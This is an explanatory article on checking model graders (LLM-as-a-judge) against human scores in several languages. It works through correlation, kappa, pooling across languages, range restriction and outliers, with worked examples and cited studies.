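# Checking a model grader against human scores in several languages: what correlation can and cannot show

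## Model graders, gold scores and the usual validation check

A model grader is a language model that scores or ranks text written by another model. Some graders are general-purpose models prompted with a description of the task, and others have had extra training only for grading. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Before relying on a grader, researchers are supposed to compare its scores with human scores for the same text, usually by calculating a correlation. The correlation is fairly easy to interpret for one language, but with several languages, each has its own correlation, and the reason they differ is rarely obvious.

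Graders come in three common forms, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with sample prompts. A grader can give a score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for each of four named qualities of a news summary. It can give a verdict, such as yes or no on whether an article supports a certain sentence. Or it can give a preference between two answers, often with a tie allowed and sometimes with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad".

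People use model graders because expert raters are slow, expensive and not perfectly consistent. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words that a text shares with a reference text. They cost almost nothing, but they work badly for stories or instructions, where two good answers may have few words in common. A model grader can work without a reference text, and users can change its criteria by editing the prompt. Model graders are most tempting for low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training models, because qualified raters are hardest to find there, but the grader is also likely to be weakest in those languages.

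Model graders have been adopted quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four large conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model grader. In 2025, 46% did, and graders were more common than human evaluation (43%) for the first time. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the grader against human judgements. If the 46% and the 16% are both shares of all that year's papers, about one in three papers that used a grader made this check.

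### How the check works

The researchers first draw a set of items, each consisting of a prompt and the output it produced. Experts or paid crowd workers then score each item. If several raters score the same item, the researchers combine their scores by taking the mean, the majority or the most frequent value. This is the gold score, which they treat as correct. They then run the grader on the same items, called the validation sample, and compute a coefficient that measures how well the two sets of scores match. If the coefficient looks high enough, they declare the grader valid and use it to score thousands of items that no person has scored.

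*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the coefficients in use: correlations with human ratings, rank correlations across whole systems, and agreement with human preferences or labels. None has an accepted threshold. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The rank correlations between grader and experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 depending on the quality being scored, and kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.452 for the predicted outcome. The paper calls the alignment "robust" and the kappa "substantial", though most readers would call that kappa moderate.

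*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has a better version of the check, because it also measures how well the human experts agree with each other. On a five-level score for 135 examples, the grader matched the experts' combined label exactly in 66.7% of cases. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs of experts. That range makes it easier to accept the conclusion that the grader can be used at scale, since a lot of disagreement among raters limits how well any grader can do.

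A grader's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on how researchers build the gold score as on the grader itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 medical studies in which graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%.

### The coefficients

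Write $x_i$ for the gold score of item $i$, $y_i$ for the grader's score, and $n$ for the number of items. **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages. $r$ ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to all the grader's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change $r$.

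**Spearman correlation** ($\rho$) is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores. Ranks run from the lowest score to the highest, and tied items get the average of the positions they occupy. Spearman correlation is 1 when the grader puts the items in the same order as people do, even if the relationship between the scores isn't linear.

**Kendall correlation** ($\tau$) works with pairs of items. A pair is concordant if grader and people put its two items in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

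$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties. The usual variant for tied scores, tau-b, divides $C-D$ by $\sqrt{P_x P_y}$, where $P_x$ is the number of pairs not tied in the gold scores and $P_y$ is the number of pairs not tied in the grader's scores.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. Random guessing gives 50%. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals $C/(C+D)$, or $(1+\tau)/2$, so a Kendall correlation of 0.5 and a pairwise accuracy of 75% are the same finding, although the second sounds better.

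**Kappa** starts from exact agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both sides, and subtracts what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In this formula $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random but in their actual proportions. If 90% of the items are acceptable and the grader passes 90% of them blindly, the two sides agree 82% of the time and kappa is zero. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead penalises each miss by its squared size:

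$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (x_i-y_j)^2}$$

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be large, but the chance correction doesn't explain every published gap. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. Their best grader had an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and they attribute the difference to chance. That is hard to believe, because solving the kappa formula for $p_e$ with these figures gives an expected agreement of 0.69. Norman and colleagues describe the labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, which would put expected agreement near one third. More likely, their agreement figure leaves out the items that people called ties, and their kappa includes them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but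 two coefficients are comparable only when they cover the same items.

### Six items, worked through

Suppose people and a grader have scored the same six answers from 1 to 5.

| Item | Gold score | Grader's score | Gold rank | Grader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

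The grader is one point too generous everywhere except on item F, where the scale has run out. The averages are 2.83 and 3.67. For Pearson, the numerator comes to 8.67 and the two sums of squares to 10.83 and 7.33, so

$$r = \frac{8.67}{\sqrt{10.83 \times 7.33}} = 0.97$$

The same calculation on the ranks gives $\rho = 16.5/\sqrt{17 \times 16.5} = 0.99$. Exact agreement is one item in six, or 17%.

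The other coefficients differ even more. The human scores rank one item above the other in 14 of the 15 pairs (B and C are tied), and the grader orders 13 of those 14 the same way, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 93% and a tau-b of 0.96. Kappa is slightly negative, at −0.03, because two raters assigning these same labels at random would agree in 7 cases out of 36, a little more often than the one in six observed here. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.78, since every disagreement is by only one point.

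All of these numbers are correct, and a paper could print any one of them as the validation result. This grader is excellent for choosing the better of two answers, but not for applying a rule such as "publish everything that scores 4 or more", because it would let through three answers where people would let through two. It would also overstate average quality by 0.83 points. If it were that generous in one language and strict in another, you could not tell from a separate correlation of 0.97 in each.

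### The check in several languages

The best account of current practice is *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a survey by Doğruöz and colleagues (2026). They searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. Terms for language models and for grading matched 650 papers. Adding terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource" cut that to 49. They read those and kept the 33 in which a language model acted as a grader.

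Of the 33 papers, 23 (70 per cent) compared the grader with human scores or other gold labels in at least one language. Two tested only whether the grader was consistent with itself, and eight did neither. The 70 per cent is well above the rate Yang and colleagues found for text generation in general, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey of the 33 papers included benchmark labels as well as human scores, and its search favoured papers that mention the grader in the abstract.

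Three of the eight unchecked papers graded text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only grader of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how multilingual such models are. Another treated a grader's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, as gold labels. A further paper translated MT-Bench into Arabic and took its evidence for the grader from the English original, where GPT-4 and people agreed about 85% of the time.

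Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that validation is "still mostly done for English only", but their own paper-by-paper table shows broader coverage. Of the 23 papers with a check, 15 covered every language they worked in, three covered some of the languages, two covered only English, and three gave an overall figure without saying which languages it included. However, the 15 include two papers that dealt with a single language and another that reports a Pearson correlation of 0.948 for exam answers in English and German pooled together, which doesn't show how the grader did in either language.

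Papers also use different measures of agreement: Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, several kinds of kappa, and plain accuracy. One study in the survey, of answers in ten Indian languages, shows how much the result can depend on the choice. People and the grader agreed poorly on individual scores, with a kappa of 0.31, while the kappa for preferences between two answers was 0.49. But when the researchers used those preferences to rank the models, the human and grader rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.76.

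One of the two English-only checks is in *ECoh* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024). *ECoh* presents a family of small graders that decide whether a reply fits the conversation before it, in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. For the main test, GPT-4 wrote one coherent and one incoherent reply to each conversation, and each reply was labelled by which kind GPT-4 had been told to write. The largest multilingual grader's correlation with these labels averaged about 0.95 across languages. Linguists for each language reviewed a sample of GPT-4's output and judged more than 97% of it appropriate, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the grader agrees with human scores.

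To compare the grader with human ratings, the developers used an existing English benmark, where its correlation with ratings of relevance was 0.27. (The paper calls the coefficient Spearman's in the text and Pearson's in the table.) Some of the drop is unsurprising, since relevance is not quite the same as coherence, a yes-or-no grader cannot follow an averaged rating closely, and the replies came largely from older chatbots with cruder faults. Still, this was the only comparison with human ratings, and it found a weak correlation and did not cover the other four languages.

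In a later paper, *MEDAL*, the same three researchers (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) had professional annotators rate 100 chatbot dialogues in each of six languages and reported a separate correlation for each language. They warned that results by language are hard to generalise because the annotators differed, the dialogues were uneven in quality, and German and Spanish had only one annotator each. So even when a grader is checked in every language, it can be unclear what the differences between languages mean.

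In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers, each scored by three people. Its Pearson correlation with the gold scores was 0.68 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.61 in Basque. The lower correlations may reflect translation errors rather than worse grading, because the Spanish and Basque answers are machine translations and their gold scores are the ones people gave to the English originals. If the translation spoiled a good answer, a grader that correctly marked it down would disagree with the gold score, which would lower the correlation.

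The order of the languages is not stable either. Basque was slightly ahead of Spanish on the first benchmark, but on RECON, a second benchmark in the same paper, GPT-5.2 reached 0.82 in Spanish and only 0.70 in Basque. The grader and the languages were the same in both tests, and only the items and the source of the gold scores changed. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote each answer to match a target score, and that target was used as the gold score instead of a human rating.

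## Deciding what the grader will be used to claim

Whether a correlation of 0.70 in Basque is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the scores. The scores have four common uses in multilingual work, and each use needs its own evidence.

| Use | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models within one language | Model A writes better Basque than model B | Grader and people put models in the same order in that language |
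| Estimating average quality in one language | Model A's Basque answers average 3.8 out of 5 | The average gap between grader and gold scores in that language |
| Applying one pass mark to all languages | Publish every answer that scores 4 or more | The shares of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers, for each language |
| Comparing quality between languages | Model A is better in Spanish than in Basque | The average gap between grader and gold scores in both languages, and gold scores that mean the same in both |

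Correlation is direct evidence for the first use, ranking, because it roughly measures whether the grader and the humans put answers in the same order. A low correlation is also evidence against using the grader with a pass mark, because a grader that puts answers in the wrong order will make mistakes at any threshold. But no correlation is high enough to support any of the last three uses by itself.

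### Why a high correlation is not enough

The reason Pearson correlation ignores such changes of scale, as noted earlier, takes only a line of algebra. Replace each score $x_i$ by $x_i' = a + bx_i$, where $b$ is positive. The average becomes $a + b\bar x$, so each score's distance from the average becomes

$$x_i' - \bar x' = (a + bx_i) - (a + b\bar x) = b(x_i - \bar x)$$

The constant $a$ has disappeared, and $b$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation, so it cancels too.

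Spearman and Kendall correlation are even more forgiving: any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves them as they were.

Suppose a grader's score in Spanish is always 1.5 plus half the human score. Its correlation with the human scores is exactly 1. If the human scores average 3, the grader's scores do too, so it estimates average quality perfectly. But it gives 3.5 to an answer with a human score of 4, so with a pass mark of 4, only answers with a human score of 5 pass.

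Now suppose that in Basque the same grader gives 2 plus half the gold score. The correlation is still 1. An answer with a gold score of 4 now gets a 4 and passes, so the same pass mark is a whole gold point easier in Basque. If the answers in both languages are equally good, with a gold average of 3, the grader reports 3.5 for Basque and 3 for Spanish. In general, for two languages with the same $b$ but different constants $a_1$ and $a_2$,

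$$\bar y_1 - \bar y_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + b(\bar x_1 - \bar x_2)$$

where $\bar y$ is the grader's average and $\bar x$ the gold average. Only the second term is about quality. The first is a scale shift, which correlations within each language cannot detect (published measurements of such shifts come later).

A real grader can also do well on one of these uses and poorly on another. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law exams, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with the average of three blind human reviews on 45 exam solutions. The Pearson correlation was 0.76. On a scale of 0 to 100, the grader's average was only 0.01 points below the reviewers', which looks almost perfect for estimating average quality. On single solutions, however, it was off by 10.8 points on average, and the pass mark is 50. Kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. (The 0.01 is partly luck. If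 the errors are roughly normal, 45 solutions pin down the average gap only to within about 4 points either way.)

Nagl and colleagues also tried five other graders. These differed in strictness but ranked the benchmark's 12 models much as GPT-5.4-mini did, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Using a different grader would therefore barely change the ranking, but it could change how many answers pass.

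Some developers test for more than correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) put 54 graders through two tests. The first required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, and 36 graders passed. Of those, 27 also passed the second, which used kappa to check whether the grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

### Single answers and whole models

To rank models, what matters is the system-level correlation. The researchers average the scores of each model over all its answers, once for the gold scores and once for the grader, and correlate the two lists of averages. Item-level correlation uses the scores of single answers. *Ties Matter* (2023), on metrics for machine translation, distinguishes three ways to calculate it: over all outputs at once, separately for each source text, or separately for each model, with an average taken at the end in the last two cases.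 *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses the version that goes text by text. With $n$ prompts, each answered by several models,

$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{sys}} = C(\bar X, \bar Y)$$

Here $C$ is any correlation coefficient, $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the human and grader scores of all the models' answers to prompt $i$, and $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the models' average human and grader scores. This item-level version measures how well the grader picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The version computed separately for each model measures how well the grader finds that model's weak answers.

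System-level and item-level correlations can differ widely. BLEU, an old word-matching metric, had system-level correlations above 0.9 for translation into English but item-level correlations below 0.5, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the models' true average qualities have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Single answers vary around their model's average with a standard deviation of 1 point, in the human scores and in the grader's scores, and the two kinds of variation are unrelated. Over all single answers, the correlation is

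$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 0.08$$

which is close to useless. But if each model's score is the average of 100 answers, the variance of the noise falls from 1 to 0.01, and the system-level correlation is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.01} = 0.90$$

Averaging only reduces errors that differ from answer to answer. If the grader is also biased for or against particular models, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the system-level correlation drops to 0.65, and even with infinitely many answers it would rise only to 0.71. The item-level correlation is still 0.08. So a grader with a weak item-level correlation can still rank models well, but we can't tell from that correlation whether it favours some models.

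Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found graders of both kinds. They took 4,000 comparisons of nine models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two anonymous models' answers, and had five graders choose between the same answers.

| Grader | Kappa, single comparisons | Kendall correlation, ranking of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
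| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

All the kappas are low, partly because of the design. Each comparison has a single user's vote, and Han and Kim removed ties from the human votes but let the graders declare them, so every tie counted against the grader. Even so, Flash-Lite and Haiku put only 2 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. Luna got 15 wrong, possibly because it ran with its reasoning switched off.

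Opus and Sonnet are the more interesting cases, because their kappas are not much lower than Haiku's but they got 6 pairs wrong. Both favoured Anthropic's models more than the voters did. For example, they ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters put it seventh. More comparisons wouldn't fix this. With up to 100 comparisons per pair of models, Opus still failed to settle on the voters' choice for 8 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference, whereas Haiku needed only 25 comparisons for 22 of them. (The voters are not necessarily right, of course. They may reward style where Opus rewards accuracy.)

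Results for the non-English comparisons were similar, with Kendall correlations from 0.17 to 0.89. However, these correlations combine all the non-English languages, so they don't support a ranking claim about any one of them.

Older metrics also make systematic errors. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BLEU scores ranked the two systems differently from human judgements in 14.1% of cases, and Wei and Jia attributed 12.7 percentage points of this to bias, which a larger test set would not remove. But they also found that a metric with a small bias can be more accurate than a small human evaluation, because averages of a few human judgements are very noisy.

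A good system-level correlation also calls for caution because it may come from easy comparisons. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of summarisation systems whose ROUGE scores were as close as the scores researchers usually compare, and found a correlation with human judgements near zero.

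A very crude method can also produce a ranking that correlates with the human one. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), about judging search results, one baseline kept an initial set of 256 human labels and assumed that every other document was irrelevant. Its labels agreed with people less than expected by chance (−0.34), yet its ranking of search systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

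### Several languages in one coefficient

Researchers often calculate a single correlation over the items from all languages. This pooled correlation reflects both how well the grader orders answers within each language and how average scores differ between languages.

Suppose two languages have equally many items, and within each language both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r_w$. In the first language the average gold score is $d$ above the overall middle and the grader's average is $e$ above it. In the second language they are the same distances below. Then the pooled correlation is

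$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{r_w + de}{\sqrt{(1+d^2)(1+e^2)}}$$

If both averages are one standard deviation from the middle and there is no correlation within either language, the pooled correlation is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$. A program could achieve that by recognising the language, starting from a high score for one and a low score for the other, and adding random noise. It would not help in choosing between two answers in the same language.

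Pooling can also make a good grader look bad:

| Correlation within each language | Gold averages ($d$) | Grader averages ($e$) | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 |

In the fourth row, the answers are equally good in both languages, but the grader scores one language higher. In the last row, it gives the higher average to the language with the worse answers.

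Both kinds of distortion occur in real data. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined statistics that might predict how difficult items in African languages are for a model. It did not test graders, but the arithmetic is the same. One statistic had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the outcome, which fell to 0.061 after controlling for language. Another statistic's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127, so anyone choosing between the two by the pooled figures would have picked the weaker predictor.

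The simplest remedy is to calculate and report the correlation separately for each language. This fixes the evidence for ranking but doesn't help with comparing languages, because it removes the differences between their averages, which are what that comparison measures.

### The SciEx exams

The correlation of 0.948 for English and German exam answers, mentioned earlier, comes from *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of university computer science exams. The researchers gave ten exams to seven language models and asked the lecturers to grade the answers as they would grade students'. Five of the exams were available in English and seven in German. Three models then graded the same answers, and the best grader was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could also read images.

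The 0.948 correlation is for whole exams, where the grade is the sum of the question scores, so many errors on single questions cancel out. With the same prompt settings, GPT-4V's correlation on single questions was 0.70 for text-only questions and 0.75 for questions with images. The 0.948 was also the highest result from 14 prompt settings for this grader, though the lowest was 0.886.

There is good evidence that GPT-4V can rank models. Its average grades put the seven models in the same order as the lecturers' did, except for swapping Mixtral and Qwen, and the Pearson correlation between the two lists of averages works out at 0.97. Its estimates of average quality are less accurate. For example, it gave Qwen 42.0%, while the lecturers gave 35.4%.

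Pooling the two languages is unlikely to explain the 0.948 on its own. By the formula above, if the correlation were only 0.80 within each language, the English and German averages would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations apart, in both the lecturers' grades and GPT-4V's, to produce a pooled correlation that high. But Dinh and colleagues broke down the grader's results by examinee, difficulty and the presence of images, not by language, so the grader could still be somewhat better in one language than in the other.

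The grader could also be stricter in one language. Suppose exam grades have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each language, the true averages are equal, and the grader takes ten points off every German exam. With half the exams in each language, a correlation of 0.95 would fall only to 0.92. Most people would still call that excellent, but many German exams that should narrowly pass would fail.

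The benchmark found that most of the models did better relative to students in English than in German. Errors by GPT-4V don't affect this finding because it uses the lecturers' grades. But if someone repeated the comparison for a new model using GPT-4V's grades, the 0.948 correlation would not be evidence that GPT-4V can compare quality between languages.

### A check on one task does not cover another

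Even a separate correlation for each language applies only to the kind of text in the validation sample. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026), Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro tested nine ways of prompting four open-weight graders in 27 languages, most of them African. The graders gave more than a million scores to translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems.

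The only human scores outside English were for translations into 11 African languages. On these, the item-level Spearman correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the grader and the prompt. The best prompting strategy, which assigns the grader an expert role, averaged 0.483 overall, but that average includes two datasets of English text. On the African translations alone, its correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.42.

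Each of these coefficients also seems to pool all 11 languages, since it is based on about as many items as the whole dataset contains. Pooling could matter a lot here because language accounted for 32.5% of the variance in the graders' translation scores, but only 3.0% when this dataset was excluded. The correlations within single languages may be lower or higher than the published ones.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human check for summaries, question answering or maths in the African languages. The translation results are a poor substitute, because the graders behaved very differently on the other tasks. The choice of grader explained 0.6% of the variance in scores for translation and 43.8% for summaries.

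Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, had the highest correlation of the four graders on the African translations under each of the four strategies in the paper's main results. But with a plain prompt on question answering, it gave human-written reference answers an average of 2.29 out of 5, on a task where average scores were generally above 4.5. With other prompts, its scores were in line with the other graders'. So someone who validated Gemma on translation and then used it with the plain prompt to estimate the quality of answers could have got an average more than two points too low.

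## Choosing items: how the spread of quality changes the coefficient

A grader's coefficient also depends on which items the researchers put in the validation sample. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o and two human raters marked several models' answers to open questions from Japan's national school tests. Across models, the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in maths and about zero in Japanese. The Japanese test had only four open questions, and the human raters gave the models scores near 25% on them, so there was little difference between models for any grader to detect. GPT-4o may still be worse at marking Japanese.

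### Range restriction

Suppose a grader is equally accurate in Spanish and Basque. In both languages its score is the gold score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The Basque answers are a mixed bag, and their gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The Spanish answers are nearly all good, and their gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlations are

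$$r_{\text{Basque}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.75^2}} = 0.80 \qquad r_{\text{Spanish}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.75^2}} = 0.55$$

The grader's errors are the same size in both languages, and only the spread of quality differs. Most readers would still conclude that the grader is much better in Basque.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Let $r$ be the correlation over the full range of items, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the gold scores in the narrower sample divided by their standard deviation in the full range. A share $r^2$ of the variance in the grader's scores follows the gold scores, and the remaining $1-r^2$ is error. Narrowing the sample multiplies the first part by $u^2$ and leaves the second part alone. The new correlation is therefore

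$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

| Spread compared with the full range ($u$) | Full correlation 0.6 | Full correlation 0.8 | Full correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The formula also works backwards. If a grader has a correlation of $r$ in one language and a lower $r'$ in another, range restriction alone would explain the gap if

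$$u = \frac{r'\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r\sqrt{1-r'^2}}$$

For a difference in spread to explain GPT-5.2's correlations on RECON (0.82 in Spanish, 0.70 in Basque), the standard deviation of the gold scores would need to be about 32% smaller in Basque than in Spanish, which anyone with the data can easily check. Spread can't explain differences between languages on FLASK, because all three languages share the English gold scores and therefore have the same spread.

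The formula assumes that the grader's errors are equally large at every level of quality. A real grader may be accurate on excellent and terrible answers but less accurate on those in between, so the formula gives only an estimate.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, show how low a correlation can fall within a narrow range of scores. In their benchmark, a model translates English sentences into another language and back, and three small graders score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. To validate the graders, they drew 300 of these round trips, equally from four bands of the score scale, and had three linguists score them too. Over the whole sample, the graders' scores correlated with each other at 0.83. Within single bands, the correlations were 0.08, −0.20, −0.23 and 0.47, although pairs of graders were within one point of each other 85% to 99% of the time.

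Burkert and colleagues attribute this to range restriction, but that can't fully explain it, because range restriction weakens a correlation without making it negative. They defined the bands by the average of the same three graders' scores. If one grader scores an item well above its band, the others have to score it lower for the average to stay inside, and this pushes their correlations below zero. The linguists' scores show the effect of range restriction more clearly because they weren't used to define the bands. Their correlation with each other was 0.71 overall and between 0.38 and 0.55 within bands.

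### Why the spread differs between languages

Most of a model's answers score near the top of the scale in languages it handles very well, and near the bottom in languages it handles very badly. Quality usually varies most in languages where the model is mediocre.

The average score limits the spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores with an average of $m$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. On the harder half of M-GATE's sentences, the average over all models was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.29 for Fijian, which limits their standard deviations to 0.31 and 0.45. For a language with an average of 0.5, the limit would be 0.50. The actual spreads could be much smaller.

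The source of the items also affects the spread of scores. Mehrabi and colleagues mostly had their graders score human-written reference texts. One grader, Aya Expanse 32B, gave these an average of 4.35, with a standard deviation of 0.68. On real model outputs, its average was 3.68 and its standard deviation was 1.41, about twice as large.

This also complicates one of their comparisons between languages. For translation, the average scores of the four high-resource languages were within 0.13 points of each other, while those of the low-resource languages differed by up to 1.60. But the high-resource translations were all human references, whereas the African languages also had machine translations of varying quality, so some of the difference must come from the choice of items.

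### A few very bad outputs

When the items vary little in quality, a problem called range restriction, even a good grader can correlate weakly with human scores. A few terrible outputs can give a bad grader a high correlation. In the classic demonstration, which predates model graders, *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results of WMT, an annual machine translation competition that ranked automatic metrics by their system-level Pearson correlation with human scores.

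For English–German, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 over 22 systems. Two of these systems were far worse than the others. Without them, the correlation was −0.01, so YiSi-2 was no use for ranking the other 20. For English–Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when Mathur and colleagues removed two systems.

An outlier can also lower the correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it.

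The same thing happens with single answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers in one language are broken, perhaps because it repeated a phrase endlessly or replied in English. The other answers average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, in both the gold scores and the grader's scores. The broken answers vary just as much but score 2.5 points lower on both sides, a gap of five standard deviations. With a share $p$ of broken answers, a gap of $D$ standard deviations and a correlation of $r_w$ within each group, the overall correlation is

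$$r = \frac{r_w + p(1-p)D^2}{1+p(1-p)D^2}$$

If the grader's scores are unrelated to quality within each group, the overall correlation is still 0.54. If the within-group correlation $r_w$ is 0.5, the overall correlation is 0.77. In a second language with no broken answers, the same grader would get 0.50, so it would look better in the language where the model being graded fails more often.

Spearman correlation is less vulnerable, because a terrible answer can only be last in the ranking, however bad it is. In the example with no correlation within the groups, it would be about 0.14. WMT used Spearman correlation in its early years. It switched to Pearson in 2014 because many systems had nearly equal scores, and Spearman penalised metrics heavily for putting those systems in a different order.

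Mathur and colleagues suggest a simple rule for finding outliers. For human scores $s$, calculate

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|) \qquad z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

and set aside anything with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. They apply the rule only to the human scores. A system that people find ordinary and the metric finds terrible is evidence of an error by the metric, so removing it would hide the error.

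They recommend calculating the correlation both with and without outliers, and plotting the two sets of scores. The plot may be more useful for model graders, because the outlier rule often fails on single answers scored from 1 to 5. If more than half the answers have the same gold score, the MAD is zero.

### Kappa when nearly all the labels are the same

Kappa has a similar weakness, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990, as *AdversaBench* (2026) recounts. If two sides each label a share $q$ of the items "correct" and the rest "incorrect", their expected agreement is

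$$p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

When $q$ is 50%, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. When $q$ is 99%, it is 98.02%, so two graders that agree on 98% of the items have a kappa slightly below zero.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five graders label prompts for testing whether coding models comply with malicious requests. In four of its prompt collections, more than 99% of the prompts had the same final label, and kappa was close to zero even though the graders agreed on almost every prompt. This did not happen in collections with a mixture of labels.

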